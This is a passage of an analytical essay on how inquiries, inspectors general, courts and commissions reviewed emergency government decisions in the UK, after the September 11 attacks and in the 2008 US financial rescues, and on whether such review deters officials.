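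Personal consequences are rarer still. Andrew Williams notes in *Public inquiries: are they fit for purpose?* (2026), a paper for the Nuffield Foundation, that few prosecutions follow an inquiry. A 2011 report on the death of Baha Mousa, an Iraqi civilian, in British army custody found criminal conduct, but nobody faced trial afterwards. In May 2026 police were still investigating 53 people over the Post Office's Horizon computer system, and the officer in charge said the work might take another five years. That month the police also promised to send prosecutors all their Grenfell files by September, more than nine years after the fire. In terms of the deterrence model, the chance of a sanction is small, and a sanction that arrives so late carries little weight.

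Major reviews of the inquiry system have not led to coordinated reform, according to Williams, a law professor at Warwick University, who calls this a significant political failure. He lists reviews by the House of Lords in 2014 and 2024, the campaign group JUSTICE, the Institute for Government and the Scottish Parliament. The government replied to the Lords in 2025, and a House of Commons committee has since begun another review. One change is that a minister considering an inquiry must now consult a colleague in the Cabinet Office.

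Parliament is considering a larger change, a bill known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 football stadium disaster. It would oblige public officials to be honest and to cooperate actively with investigations, with criminal penalties in some cases. The prime minister had promised to introduce it by April 2025. A year after that date, Parliament had still not passed it, according to *Why reform is needed*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Spectator Australia reported that the Cabinet Office was reviewing the whole system while the bill went through Parliament, and had not decided how much to change.

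Such a duty could deter officials more than shorter or cheaper inquiries would, because it should help investigators find abuse. An official who expects to hand over early drafts and messages has less hope of hiding a bad motive. The duty's effect will depend on whether prosecutors use the penalties.

Williams would go further and end the government's exclusive power to start an inquiry. He proposes an independent Council of Inquiries to advise Parliament, which could order an inquiry under published criteria when ministers had refused to. The council would also check whether governments carried out inquiries' recommendations. An official could no longer rely on a friendly minister to prevent an inquiry. But one of his criteria is that other methods of justice have failed, so the council would still act long after a ninety-minute order had caused harm.

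Williams says that researchers have hardly studied how victims and witnesses experience British inquiries. None of the studies above compares how officials behaved before and after an inquiry, or compares departments that had an inquiry with similar ones that did not. The evidence on inquiries is therefore mostly about ministers' motives, costs and paperwork.

### What inspectors general can count

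American inspectors general produce far more numbers. Twice a year they report to Congress on the spending they have questioned in audits, the money departments could put to better use, and the recommendations departments have yet to carry out. Supporters use these totals to show that the offices pay for themselves. The totals are weak evidence of deterrence and can even suggest the opposite of the truth.

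Suppose two departments would each waste $100 million a year without oversight, and each has an inspector general who finds half of the waste that occurs. In one department, officials fear the inspector and waste only $20 million, so the inspector finds $10 million. In the other, officials are not afraid and waste the full $100 million, so the inspector finds $50 million. Judged by waste found, the second inspector looks five times as useful, although the first prevented $80 million of waste that appears in no report.

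The claimed savings are also only potential. An auditor may question a payment that later turns out to be proper, or identify money that the department never recovers. Totals will rise when budgets rise, since there is more spending to question.

Acceptance rates have a different flaw. A department can agree to rewrite a manual without changing how its leaders behave, and an inspector general who wants a good record can ask for things the department was already willing to do. A high rate may therefore mean only that the inspector didn't ask for much.

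### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Donald Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. He did not give Congress the notice or the reasons that the law requires. Eight of them sued on February 12. CBS News reported that the eight had worked at the Small Business Administration and the Departments of Agriculture, Defense, Education, Health and Human Services, Labor, State, and Veterans Affairs. The White House called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

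Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the president had broken the law, which she called "obvious", but she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general. In the passages quoted by Government Executive (2025), she reasoned that failing to notify Congress broke a statute but wasn't the kind of extraordinary situation that would justify reinstating them. She postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in a separate case about the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

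Reinstatement might not have lasted long anyway, since the president could have given notice and dismissed the officials again a month later. Still, the ruling had little effect on the president. The judge said the dismissed officials "deserved better from their government", but other inspectors general had learned that an unlawful dismissal could stand. That gives them a reason to avoid reviews that might get them dismissed, and officials who know this have less reason to fear being reviewed.

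The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Storch v. Hegseth*, the lawsuit named after the former inspector general of the Defense Department, lists the case as ongoing. The inspector general offices have survived, but their survival does not show how readily the people in them will investigate the leaders of their own departments.

The dismissals suddenly changed the strength of review in some departments and not in others, a contrast researchers usually lack. In principle, they could compare how the 17 agencies behaved before and after January 2025 with how the rest did. But the president didn't choose the 17 at random, and he may have had reasons connected with what those departments were about to do. Officials elsewhere also saw what had happened, just as Brazilian mayors heard about their neighbors' audits on the radio, so the other departments are not a clean comparison.

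The hardest part would be measuring misconduct. If the 17 agencies published fewer critical findings after 2025, officials might be behaving better, or inspectors might be looking less hard. Researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on the inspectors, like the one Olken got by having engineers dig holes in the village roads.

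## Reviews of counterterrorism after the September 11 attacks

The 9/11 Commission, the most famous review of the September 11 attacks, asked why the US government had failed to stop al-Qaeda. It therefore mainly judged years of inaction and did not examine the fast decisions made afterward. Six days after the attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the CIA to capture and hold terrorism suspects, and by early October he had ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept communications without warrants. Inspectors general, courts, a prosecutor and a Senate committee reviewed those decisions, in some cases more than a decade later.

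Blame for inaction pushes officials to act faster next time. Only reviews of what the government did after the attacks could make them more careful about going too far.

### The 9/11 Commission

Bush signed the law creating the Commission on November 27, 2002, more than fourteen months after the attacks. Victims' families had campaigned for it. According to The Center Square, an American news service, the administration had at first opposed it, arguing that congressional investigations were enough. *Birth of the 9/11 Commission* describes an awkward start, in which both the chair and the vice chair had to be replaced. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, took over a panel of five Republicans and five Democrats.

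The Commission began with about $3 million and eighteen months. It eventually received $15 million, a small fraction of what Britain has spent on its COVID-19 inquiry, and Congress extended its deadline by two months, to July 26, 2004. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the 9-11 Commission*, its staff of nearly 80 had interviewed more than 1,000 people by March 2004 and obtained over two million pages of documents. The Commission subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and New York City, and settled all three disputes without going to court. The White House guarded the president's daily intelligence briefings more closely. Four people read the items the Commission had asked for and summarized the important ones for the other members in a 7,000-word report.

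The CIA did not give the Commission everything it asked for, although Slade Gorton, a Republican member, said the Commission's requests were all met, "but always after a lot of resistance and criticism", according to KRDO, a Colorado television station. The Commission's account of the plot relied partly on what prisoners had told interrogators in the CIA's secret prisons. The Commission could submit questions, but it could not speak to the interrogators or control whether they asked the questions. The CIA videotaped the interrogations of two prisoners in 2002, did not tell the Commission about the tapes, and destroyed them in 2005. Kean and Hamilton wrote in 2008 that the people who had kept quiet about the tapes "obstructed our investigation".

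Many of the Commission's records took much longer to come out than its report. The National Archives (2026) released the record of its interview with Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney in November 2022. The records of its interviews with former CIA director George Tenet and former national security advisor Condoleezza Rice were still awaiting release in the summer of 2026.

In July 2004 the Commission published a unanimous report with 41 recommendations. Gorton later said that he and others had decided against writing minority opinions that would weaken its impact. The Commission blamed the government as a whole and avoided singling out officials, much as the Swedish tsunami commission focused on the system the following year. That probably made unanimity easier, but it gave individual officials little to fear.

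Within five months, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, which created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies and wrote the new National Counterterrorism Center into law. The American Interest's *Blinking Red* (2014), a review of an insider's book about the law, describes how the bill nearly failed. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, insisted on protecting the Pentagon's control over its own intelligence agencies. At one point the bill's passage depended on whether it said the director must not "abrogate" or must not "compromise" the military chain of command. The concessions left the director without the budget and personnel powers to overrule the secretary of defense.

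After the 9/11 Commission closed in August 2004, its members set up a private group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, which graded the government's progress in December 2005. Its *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005) gave one A-minus, twelve grades in the B range, nine in the C range, twelve Ds and five Fs, and marked two items incomplete. The commissioners had a reason to grade harshly, since bad grades made news and put pressure on Congress.

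Recommendations that would have restrained the government's new powers got particularly low grades. The new director and the counterterrorism center each got a B, but common standards with allies for detaining terrorism suspects got an F. A civil liberties board meant to oversee the new powers got a D because, four years after the attacks, it had no staff, office or confirmed chair.

### Why some recommendations passed

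Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, analyzed 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, he argues that commissions get their influence from their independence, their members' standing and their bipartisan agreement. These qualities usually matter only after a disaster or scandal, when existing arrangements are unpopular and politicians need a proposal to rally around. He also found that commissions had more influence when the executive branch created them and when they had a narrow task.

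The 9/11 Commission succeeded with only two of Tama's four advantages, a crisis and unanimity. It lacked the other two because Congress created it and its task was very broad. The victims' families and the 2004 election may explain its success. One legislator called the families the most powerful lobby he had ever seen, and the Commission timed its publicity for the presidential campaign.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence, is more pessimistic. In *9/11* (Zegart 2007), a blog post about her book on the attacks, she describes tracking about 340 proposals for intelligence reform from a dozen studies published between 1991 and 2001. The government did not carry out the great majority. This finding fits Tama's theory, because most of those studies appeared when there was no crisis.

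They differ partly over what counts as success. Tama requires only that a commission prompt a new law or policy, whether or not the policy works. In Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, the intelligence scholar Erik Dahl notes that this is a rather low standard, though he thinks it reasonable because most commissions disband before anyone carries out their proposals.

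Zegart's explanation best accounts for which proposals failed. Congress was willing to reorganize the CIA but not to take power away from its own committees. The Commission had called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and urged Congress to give the intelligence committees power over spending. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart reports that only the Senate voted on this idea, rejecting it 73 to 24. All but one member of the Appropriations Committee voted against it, and the exception also sat on the Intelligence Committee, so he stood to keep the power anyway.

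She also argues that voters give members of Congress little reason to oversee intelligence work, which is secret, brings no roads or bridges to their districts and has few interest groups behind it. The House limited how long members could serve on its intelligence committee, so many left around the time they had learned the subject. For more than forty years, the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, could not audit the CIA. The secret programs were therefore unlikely to face regular audits, the kind of review best supported by experimental evidence.

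Zegart acknowledges that congressional oversight may be stronger than it looks from her counts of hearings and bills. Officials sometimes drop a plan because they imagine having to defend it at a hearing, which some intelligence officers call "the threat of the green felt table", and her counts don't measure this effect.

Some recommendations that at first went unmet were adopted later. Publishing the total intelligence budget, for example, got an F in 2005, but Congress required it in 2007. By the tenth anniversary of the attacks, the government had at least partly carried out 32 of the 41 recommendations, according to a member quoted in The Washington Times (2011). The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), released for the 25th anniversary, finds that the adopted reforms have largely achieved their main aim of preventing another attack on that scale.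 It also says that luck, alert citizens and foreign police helped.

The absence of another such attack is weaker evidence that the reforms worked than it seems. If such attacks would happen about once a century without any reform, the chance of 25 years without one would be 78 percent. If they would happen about once every ten years, the chance would be only 8 percent, and the reforms would deserve much more credit. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. The committee itself cites a failure soon after the reforms. In December 2009, the CIA and the new counterterrorism center both had information about a man who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, but nobody put it together.

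### Warrantless surveillance

On October 4, 2001, Bush authorized the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries if it suspected that one party had links to al-Qaeda. The agency also collected records of calls and emails in bulk. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required approval from a special court for wiretaps of this kind. A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the opinions that declared the program lawful. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of the program until August 2002.

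One useful check on the program was that each authorization lapsed after about 45 days, and the White House wanted the attorney general to certify every renewal. By early 2004 Yoo had left, and Jack Goldsmith, the new head of his office, had concluded that part of the program lacked a legal basis. In March, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in the hospital, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the renewal, and the White House counsel signed instead.

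The Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes how Justice Department and FBI officials considered resigning and how the White House agreed to modify the program. The NSA stopped collecting email records in bulk but resumed about four months later, in July 2004, with the FISA court's approval.

The public learned of the warrantless wiretaps from the *New York Times* on December 16, 2005. A federal judge in Detroit ruled the program unconstitutional in August 2006. An appeals court threw out the case the following year because the plaintiffs, who included journalists and lawyers, could not prove that the NSA had monitored them. By then the administration had placed the remaining interceptions under FISA court orders.

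Customers also sued telephone companies for helping the NSA. In July 2006 a judge in San Francisco allowed a suit against AT&T to proceed. The suit might have led to heavy damages and forced the government to disclose what it had done. Congress prevented this with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008, which required courts to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that the president had authorized the company's help and that the company had received written assurance that it was lawful. The judge dismissed more than thirty suits in June 2009.

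The same act ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the program within a year. Congress therefore protected the companies before it had the review's findings. The review came out in July 2009, five weeks after the suits ended and nearly eight years after the program began.

The inspectors general interviewed more than 200 people, but Ashcroft, Yoo, Tenet and David Addington, a former top aide to Cheney, refused to talk to them, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009). Most inspectors general have no power to force former officials to testify. The five still criticized Yoo's legal work and the decision to rely on him alone, and they could not show that the program had done much to stop terrorism. The public saw only a short version of the report in 2009. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) released a partly declassified text of the full report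 in 2015, after the *New York Times* sued.

No official was punished for ordering or running the program. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who had tipped off the *Times*, spent years under criminal investigation. Prosecutors never charged him, but a court publicly censured him in 2016.

### Detention and interrogation

In August 2002 Yoo's office approved ten harsh interrogation techniques for the CIA, including waterboarding, which simulates drowning. John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, opened a review in January 2003 after learning of abuses and a prisoner's death at secret prisons. In May 2004 he reported that interrogators had waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, 183 times. They had also threatened another prisoner with a handgun and a power drill without authorization. Helgerson found no evidence that the techniques had stopped an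 imminent attack.

Tenet suspended the techniques within weeks. Helgerson's report was one reason, but the press had also just exposed abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and Goldsmith had withdrawn one of the main legal opinions. In May 2005 the Justice Department approved the techniques again. The new opinions drew on Helgerson's findings to add safeguards, such as limits on how often interrogators could waterboard a prisoner. In 2007 Michael Hayden, by then the CIA's director, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office.

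The courts meanwhile reviewed military detention. Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan in 2001, spent more than two years in military custody without charge. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, in June 2004, the Supreme Court ruled that he was entitled to know why the government was holding him and to challenge its reasons before a neutral decision-maker. Eight of the nine justices rejected the government's claim that it could hold him without such a hearing, but five justices accepted that Congress had authorized the detention of enemy fighters. The government never gave Hamdi a hearing. It sent him to Saudi Arabia that October on condition that he give up his citizenship.

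Nine days after the ruling, the Pentagon set up military tribunals for the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. The tribunals reviewed 558 prisoners and confirmed that 520, or 93 percent, were enemy combatants. The prisoners had no lawyers at the hearings and usually could not see the secret evidence.

In December 2005 Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment but gave officers a defense if they had reasonably believed their conduct was lawful. It also restricted Guantánamo prisoners' access to the courts. In June 2006 the Supreme Court struck down the military commissions that Bush had created to try prisoners. That fall Congress passed the Military Commissions Act, which authorized new commissions, removed the prisoners' right to habeas corpus, and extended the officers' defense back to September 11, 2001. The defense worked as an indemnity,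 though a narrower one than the 1863 law provided.

In June 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Boumediene v. Bush*, by five votes to four, that Congress could not take habeas corpus away from the Guantánamo prisoners. Lakhdar Boumediene, an Algerian whom Bosnian police had arrested in October 2001, had been held there for more than six years. A judge ordered his release in November 2008 for lack of evidence, and he left for France in May 2009. Seton Hall University's *No Hearing Habeas* (2012) found that prisoners won 59 percent of the first 34 cases decided after *Boumediene*. After an appeals court told judges to give the government's evidence more weight, prisoners won only one of the next twelve.

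John Durham, a federal prosecutor, began a criminal investigation into the destroyed tapes in 2008 and decided against charges in 2010. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder widened Durham's investigation to include the treatment of prisoners, but said he would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith within the Justice Department's legal advice. Durham looked into the treatment of 101 prisoners, opened full investigations into two deaths and closed both in August 2012 without charges.

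His investigation also hindered the Senate Intelligence Committee, which began a study of the program in 2009 but could not interview CIA officers while they faced possible prosecution. Its staff worked from some six million pages of documents and from earlier interviews, many of them Helgerson's. The summary, published in December 2014, found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, 26 of them wrongly even by its own rules, and had misled the White House, Congress and the Justice Department about the program's results. The CIA admitted failings but disputed some of the conclusions, including that the techniques had produced no useful intelligence. Most of the committee's Republicans also dissented.

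The table separates the CIA's interrogations from military detention, because one ended and the other did not.

| | Warrantless surveillance | CIA interrogation | Detention at Guantánamo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2001 | August 2002 | January 2002 |
| Time to first review | 10 months until the NSA's inspector general learned of it; almost 5 years to a court ruling | 1 year 9 months, by the CIA's inspector general | 2 years 5 months, by the Supreme Court |
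| Time until the public could read an official review | 7 years 9 months | 7 years, when a court case forced the release of Helgerson's report | 2 years 5 months |
| What stopped | Wiretapping on the president's authority alone, in 2007 | The techniques, last used in 2007 | Detention with no access to a court |
| What Congress made lawful | Similar surveillance under court-approved procedures; the companies' past help | Not the techniques, but officers gained a defense | New military commissions |
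| Who was punished | Nobody who ordered or ran it | Nobody who ordered it; one CIA contractor went to prison for beating a man outside the program | Nobody who ordered it |

Even mild penalties were rare. Jose Rodriguez, who had the tapes destroyed, received a letter of reprimand in 2011, four years after he retired. The Justice Department's ethics office found that Yoo and his superior, Jay Bybee, had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official reduced the finding to poor judgment. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had spoken publicly about waterboarding, went to prison for giving a reporter a covert officer's name.

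### Did internal review curb the programs?

Goldsmith's 2012 book *Power and Constraint* argues that outside scrutiny did constrain the president. He describes government lawyers, inspectors general, journalists, human rights groups and courts as a network that watched the president more closely than in any earlier war. By the time Bush left office, the government had given up waterboarding and secret prisons and put its surveillance under a court's supervision.

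The March 2004 confrontation is the strongest evidence for this view, but it wasn't really after-the-fact review. Comey could stop the renewal because the program needed a new signature every 45 days, and because he and Goldsmith had not written the original opinions. If Bush had signed one permanent order in 2001, they would have had much less power over it. The expiry date gave new officials a regular chance to refuse, which is evidence for giving emergency orders about AI models an expiry date too.

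The prospect of later review affected the CIA and the FBI differently. In 2002, FBI agents were questioning Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first important prisoner, when the CIA began to use harsher methods. Pasquale D'Amuro, who led the FBI's counterterrorism work, later told the Justice Department's inspector general that he had warned the FBI director, Robert Mueller, that the bureau would one day have to testify about the interrogations. He wanted it to be able to say that it had not taken part. Mueller kept his agents out of interrogations that used those methods.

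The CIA also expected trouble, but it sought legal protection. In July 2002 its lawyers drafted a request for a promise that nobody would be prosecuted. The Justice Department refused to give one in advance, so the agency relied on Yoo's opinions. In 2005 Rodriguez had the tapes destroyed, partly because he feared the reaction if the public saw them. Fear of review deterred the FBI, but it led CIA officials to seek legal cover and destroy evidence. One likely reason for the difference is that FBI agents regularly testify in criminal trials, so they were used to defending their methods in public. The two agencies also differed in their training and orders.

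The Senate committee attributed the end of the CIA program only partly to internal review. It concluded that the program had effectively ended by 2006 because of press leaks, other countries' reluctance to host prisons, and legal and oversight concerns. The inspector general's report may have mattered most as a source for others. The committee used the inspector general's interviews, and Holder reopened the question of prosecution in 2009 after reading the report. Shirin Sinnar, a law professor at Stanford, reached a similar view in a 2013 study of five inspector general reviews of national security programs. She found that the reviews were good at exposing abuses but rarely brought relief to victims or consequences for senior officials.

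### Did review make the programs permanent?

Critics of Goldsmith's account say that review removed the worst legal defects and so made the programs easier to keep. Goldsmith partly agrees. He thinks President Barack Obama could continue much of Bush's policy because courts and Congress had already approved it.

Surveillance fits this claim best. Section 702 of the 2008 law lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad with American companies' help and without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. IANS's *25 years after 9/11 attacks, lawmakers warn US security framework is 'fraying'* reports that Jamil Jaffer of George Mason University's law school called it "the single most valuable intelligence collection authority" at the House committee's anniversary hearing in May 2026 and asked Congress to make it permanent. The committee acknowledges that intelligence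 powers have been abused and presents a 2024 law that tightened the rules as the latest in a series of necessary reforms.

But approval could also be withdrawn. The FISA court had allowed the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk since 2006. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed this in 2013, the civil liberties board that had earned a D in 2005 examined the program. In January 2014 a majority of its members concluded that the program had no sound legal basis, and the board found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board was therefore worth having, although it took years to start work. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

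Detention also continued, although on a much smaller scale. The United States has held about 780 people at Guantánamo since 2002, and fifteen were still there in January 2025. *Boumediene* allowed detainees to challenge their detention in court, but *Hamdi* had already confirmed that the government could hold enemy fighters without trial until the end of the conflict, which has no obvious end.

President Obama banned the CIA's harsh interrogation techniques by executive order in January 2009, and Congress wrote the ban into law in 2015, a year after the Senate Intelligence Committee published its summary. Congress had given the interrogators legal protection in 2005 and 2006 but had never authorized what they did, so Obama could end the practice without Congress repealing a law or the agencies losing a power they were fighting to keep. By contrast, Congress excused the telephone companies'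 past help with surveillance and authorized more of it in the same statute.

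## Reviews of the 2008 financial rescues

In September 2008 the American financial system came close to collapse, and within weeks officials committed hundreds of billions of dollars to prop it up. The public knew about these decisions almost at once, unlike the secret programs that followed September 11, so reviewers could start early. Congress was debating review of the spending before it approved the money.

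### The emergency decisions

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, normally lends only to banks. Section 13(3), added to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932, let it lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the borrower offered security and could not get credit elsewhere. In March 2008, the Fed used this power to help the investment bank Bear Stearns, making its first such loans since the 1930s.

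Its largest loan to a single company came six months later. American International Group (AIG), a giant insurer, had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage debt, and when house prices fell its customers demanded cash. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018), filed in a later lawsuit, shows how fast AIG's need for cash grew. On Friday, September 12, AIG said it needed $13 to $18 billion. The figure was $45 billion by Sunday, $75 billion by Monday and $93 billion by Tuesday, and the company expected to run out of money on Wednesday.

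The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked private banks to arrange a rescue of AIG. They worked through Monday night on a $75 billion loan that would have given the lenders 79.9 percent of the company, but decided it was too risky even on those terms. On Tuesday afternoon the Fed's governors approved an $85 billion loan for the same stake. All but one of AIG's twelve directors voted to accept it that evening, because the alternative was bankruptcy.

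Officials said they demanded ownership because taxpayers deserved a return for the risk, AIG's shareholders did not deserve a windfall, and other troubled firms would stop looking for private money if the government offered better terms. Federal help for AIG eventually reached $182.3 billion, and the government made a $22.7 billion profit on it.

The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) needed a new law, so on September 20 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a three-page draft asking for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. The draft made his decisions "non-reviewable and committed to agency discretion" and barred any court from examining them. Congress rejected those terms. The act it passed on October 3 created a special inspector general and a congressional panel to oversee the fund, but it stopped courts from blocking the fund's purchases unless the Treasury violated the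 Constitution. Eleven days later Paulson announced that he would spend $250 billion on bank shares instead of mortgage assets, so the reviewers had to judge a program that Congress had barely discussed.

### An inquiry that reported after the reform

In May 2009 Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Like the 9/11 Commission, it mainly studied the years before the emergency, but it had six Democratic and four Republican members, whereas the 9/11 Commission had five of each. It interviewed more than 700 witnesses on a budget of $9.8 million and published a 633-page report on January 27, 2011.

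The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Conclusions* call the crisis avoidable and blame weak regulation, reckless borrowing and badly prepared policy makers. The commission also thought the government had made the panic worse by being inconsistent in its rescues. The government saved Bear Stearns, let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail and then saved AIG a day later.

Only the six Democrats voted for the report. Three of the four Republicans, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten causes of their own in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy, a theory that every other commissioner rejected.

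The report also came too late to influence the main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress had passed six months earlier, in July 2010. Republicans wanted to repeal the act, so commissioners who took a position on the causes of the crisis were also taking sides on an existing law. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *An Examination of Attacks Against the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011) quotes an email that Wallison sent the day after Republicans won the House in November 2010. He wanted the dissenters to avoid saying anything that would "undermine the ability of the new House GOP to modify or repeal Dodd-Frank". The Democrats were rebutting a Republican investigation of the commission and so had a motive to choose damaging emails, but the emails were real.

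The commissioners agreed more readily about possible crimes. The law required them to refer possible offenders to prosecutors, and they did so in October 2010, according to The Intercept's *Elizabeth Warren Asks Newly Chatty FBI Director to Explain Why DOJ Didn't* (2016). Senator Warren (2016), in *Warren Letter to DOJ IG*, counted 11 referrals, naming nine people and 14 companies. Her staff had found them in records that the National Archives opened in March 2016. Wallison, who would soon reject the report, voted for five of the seven referrals considered at a September 2010 meeting, which two other Republicans missed.

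One referral concerned a December 2007 call in which AIG's chief executive told investors the company was "highly confident" of avoiding losses on part of its mortgage guarantees. The commission's lawyers believed he knew of accounting adjustments that hid $5.9 billion of losses. Prosecutors had already dropped a criminal investigation of other AIG executives in May 2010.

None of the nine people or 14 companies faced criminal charges. One person paid a $100,000 fine to settle a civil case, and another settled without paying anything personally or admitting wrongdoing. Five companies paid to settle with the Justice Department.

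Warren called this a failure that needed an explanation, while accepting that not every referral should end in a conviction. The commission's lawyers had said that every case needed further investigation. Fraud is hard to prove when executives can say they believed their own forecasts, so the prosecutors may have been right in some of these cases. But the referrals stayed secret for more than five years, so they could not damage anyone's reputation or warn executives who were deciding what to tell investors in 2011.

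### Following the money

The special inspector general for TARP (SIGTARP) started work in December 2008, while the Treasury was still handing out money. Unlike the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, it had its own criminal investigators.

SIGTARP sometimes started early enough to prevent a loss. Colonial Bank, in Alabama, applied for $553 million from the fund in 2008. SIGTARP and other investigators found that the bank's largest mortgage customer had been selling it worthless loans. The Treasury never paid the money, and the customer's chairman, Lee Farkas, was sentenced to thirty years in prison in 2011.

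National Mortgage Professional's *SIGTARP Recovers $1.58 Billion to Date* (2015) reported 200 convictions by July of that year. By the end of 2023, SIGTARP's investigations had led to the prosecution of 476 people and recovered $11.4 billion, according to its *Letter from the Special Inspector General*. Courts had sent 328 of the defendants to prison, including 75 bankers. The sum recovered had grown sevenfold since 2015 while the number of defendants had grown far less, so a few large corporate settlements probably account for most of the money.

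These are the heaviest penalties in any of the American reviews, but they fell on people who stole from the rescue or lied to get into it. The last cases included a Detroit contractor accused of charging the city for dirt he had got for free, and a man earning about $240,000 who claimed to be unemployed to get housing aid. Officials deciding whether to bail out a bank had no reason to identify with these defendants.

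SIGTARP did criticize official decisions, with much less effect. In November 2009 it examined why AIG's trading partners, including some of the world's largest banks, had received full value for contracts that they might have had to settle for less. The New York Fed had asked eight of them to accept a discount. Only UBS was willing, offering a 2 percent discount if the others did the same, and the New York Fed gave up within days. Timothy Geithner, who had led the New York Fed at the time and was by then Treasury secretary, defended the payments before Congress and kept his job.

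Christy Romero, who later ran the office, said in 2013 that the corporate culture behind the crisis "has not sufficiently changed", even though more than 300 people had been charged, convicted or sentenced in the office's cases (Taipei Times, 2013). As head of an enforcement office, she had a reason to say that its work was unfinished, but little reason to understate its deterrent effect.

Dodd-Frank required a separate audit of the Fed's emergency lending. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Reserve System* (2011) covered every emergency program from December 2007 to July 2010, a period in which loans peaked at more than $1 trillion. The auditors found no large losses, but they found that the New York Fed had awarded its biggest contracts without competition and had let some employees keep shares in companies it was helping. They made seven recommendations on contracts, conflicts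 of interest, risk management and better records of why the Fed had made each emergency decision.

The audit was useful but easy to prepare for, since the Fed knew after July 2010 exactly what the auditors would examine. POGO's *Three Takeaway Lessons from GAO Audit of Federal Reserve*, by a group that campaigns against government waste, complained that this was a one-time review and that the public would have to wait a year to see later ones. In the audit trials described earlier, officials behaved better when they already expected an audit as they spent the money. The Fed's governors did not expect one in 2008, because the law had long barred the GAO from auditing most of their lending decisions.

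### Starr International v. United States

The only full trial of a 2008 rescue came from a lawsuit by Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders. Starr was the company of Maurice Greenberg, who had run AIG until 2005. It sued the government in November 2011 on behalf of itself and other shareholders, about 275,000 of whom eventually joined. It sought more than $40 billion for the 79.9 percent of AIG that the government had received.

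Starr's two main legal theories were a "taking" and an "illegal exaction". A taking occurs when the government uses its legal power to take private property for public use, and the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay fair compensation. An illegal exaction occurs when the government demands money or property without the legal power to do so, which means the same act can't be both.

The trial lasted 37 days in the fall of 2014, and Paulson, Geithner and Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the Fed in 2008, all testified. The government had argued that its lawyers believed the rescue was legal, so the judge ordered it to hand over their confidential advice. The documents included an email from September 17, 2008, the day after the rescue, in which a lawyer at the firm advising the New York Fed wrote that the government was "on thin ice and they know it" and asked who was going to challenge it.

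The email is rare direct evidence of how someone close to a fast decision judged the risk of review. The lawyer thought the legal case was weak and a lawsuit was unlikely. A lawsuit was filed, but it did the government no lasting harm.

In June 2015, Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled in *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA* (Wheeler, 2015) that the demand for AIG's shares was an illegal exaction. Section 13(3) allowed the Fed to lend and to charge interest, but did not mention taking ownership of the borrower. The Fed also had "incidental" powers to do what its banking business required, but courts had long held that these can't create a new power that Congress never granted. AIG's directors had agreed to the demand, but Wheeler held that this did not matter because the government could have made them accept almost anything. He also found that the government had treated AIG much more harshly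 than other firms. AIG paid 12 percent interest, while Citibank and Morgan Stanley paid about 3.5 percent or less and gave up no shares.

He then awarded the shareholders nothing. An earlier ruling required him to compare what they had with what they would have had if the government had not acted at all. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt, and its shares would have been worthless.

The result depends almost entirely on that comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that AIG's shares would have been worth $100 billion in total after a rescue and nothing without one.

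| Compared with | Shareholders would have had | Shareholders had | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan and bankruptcy | $0 | $20 billion | None |
| The same loan without the demand for shares | $100 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion |

The first comparison is defensible, because Geithner testified that the government would have offered nothing more if AIG had refused its terms. A loan without the shares was probably never available. But under this rule, a company that the government saves from bankruptcy can almost never show a loss, even if the government charges an illegal price. Wheeler himself wrote that the government could often ignore the limits in section 13(3) "knowing that it will never be ordered to pay damages". In terms of the deterrence model, the government had faced a real chance of an adverse finding but no sanction.

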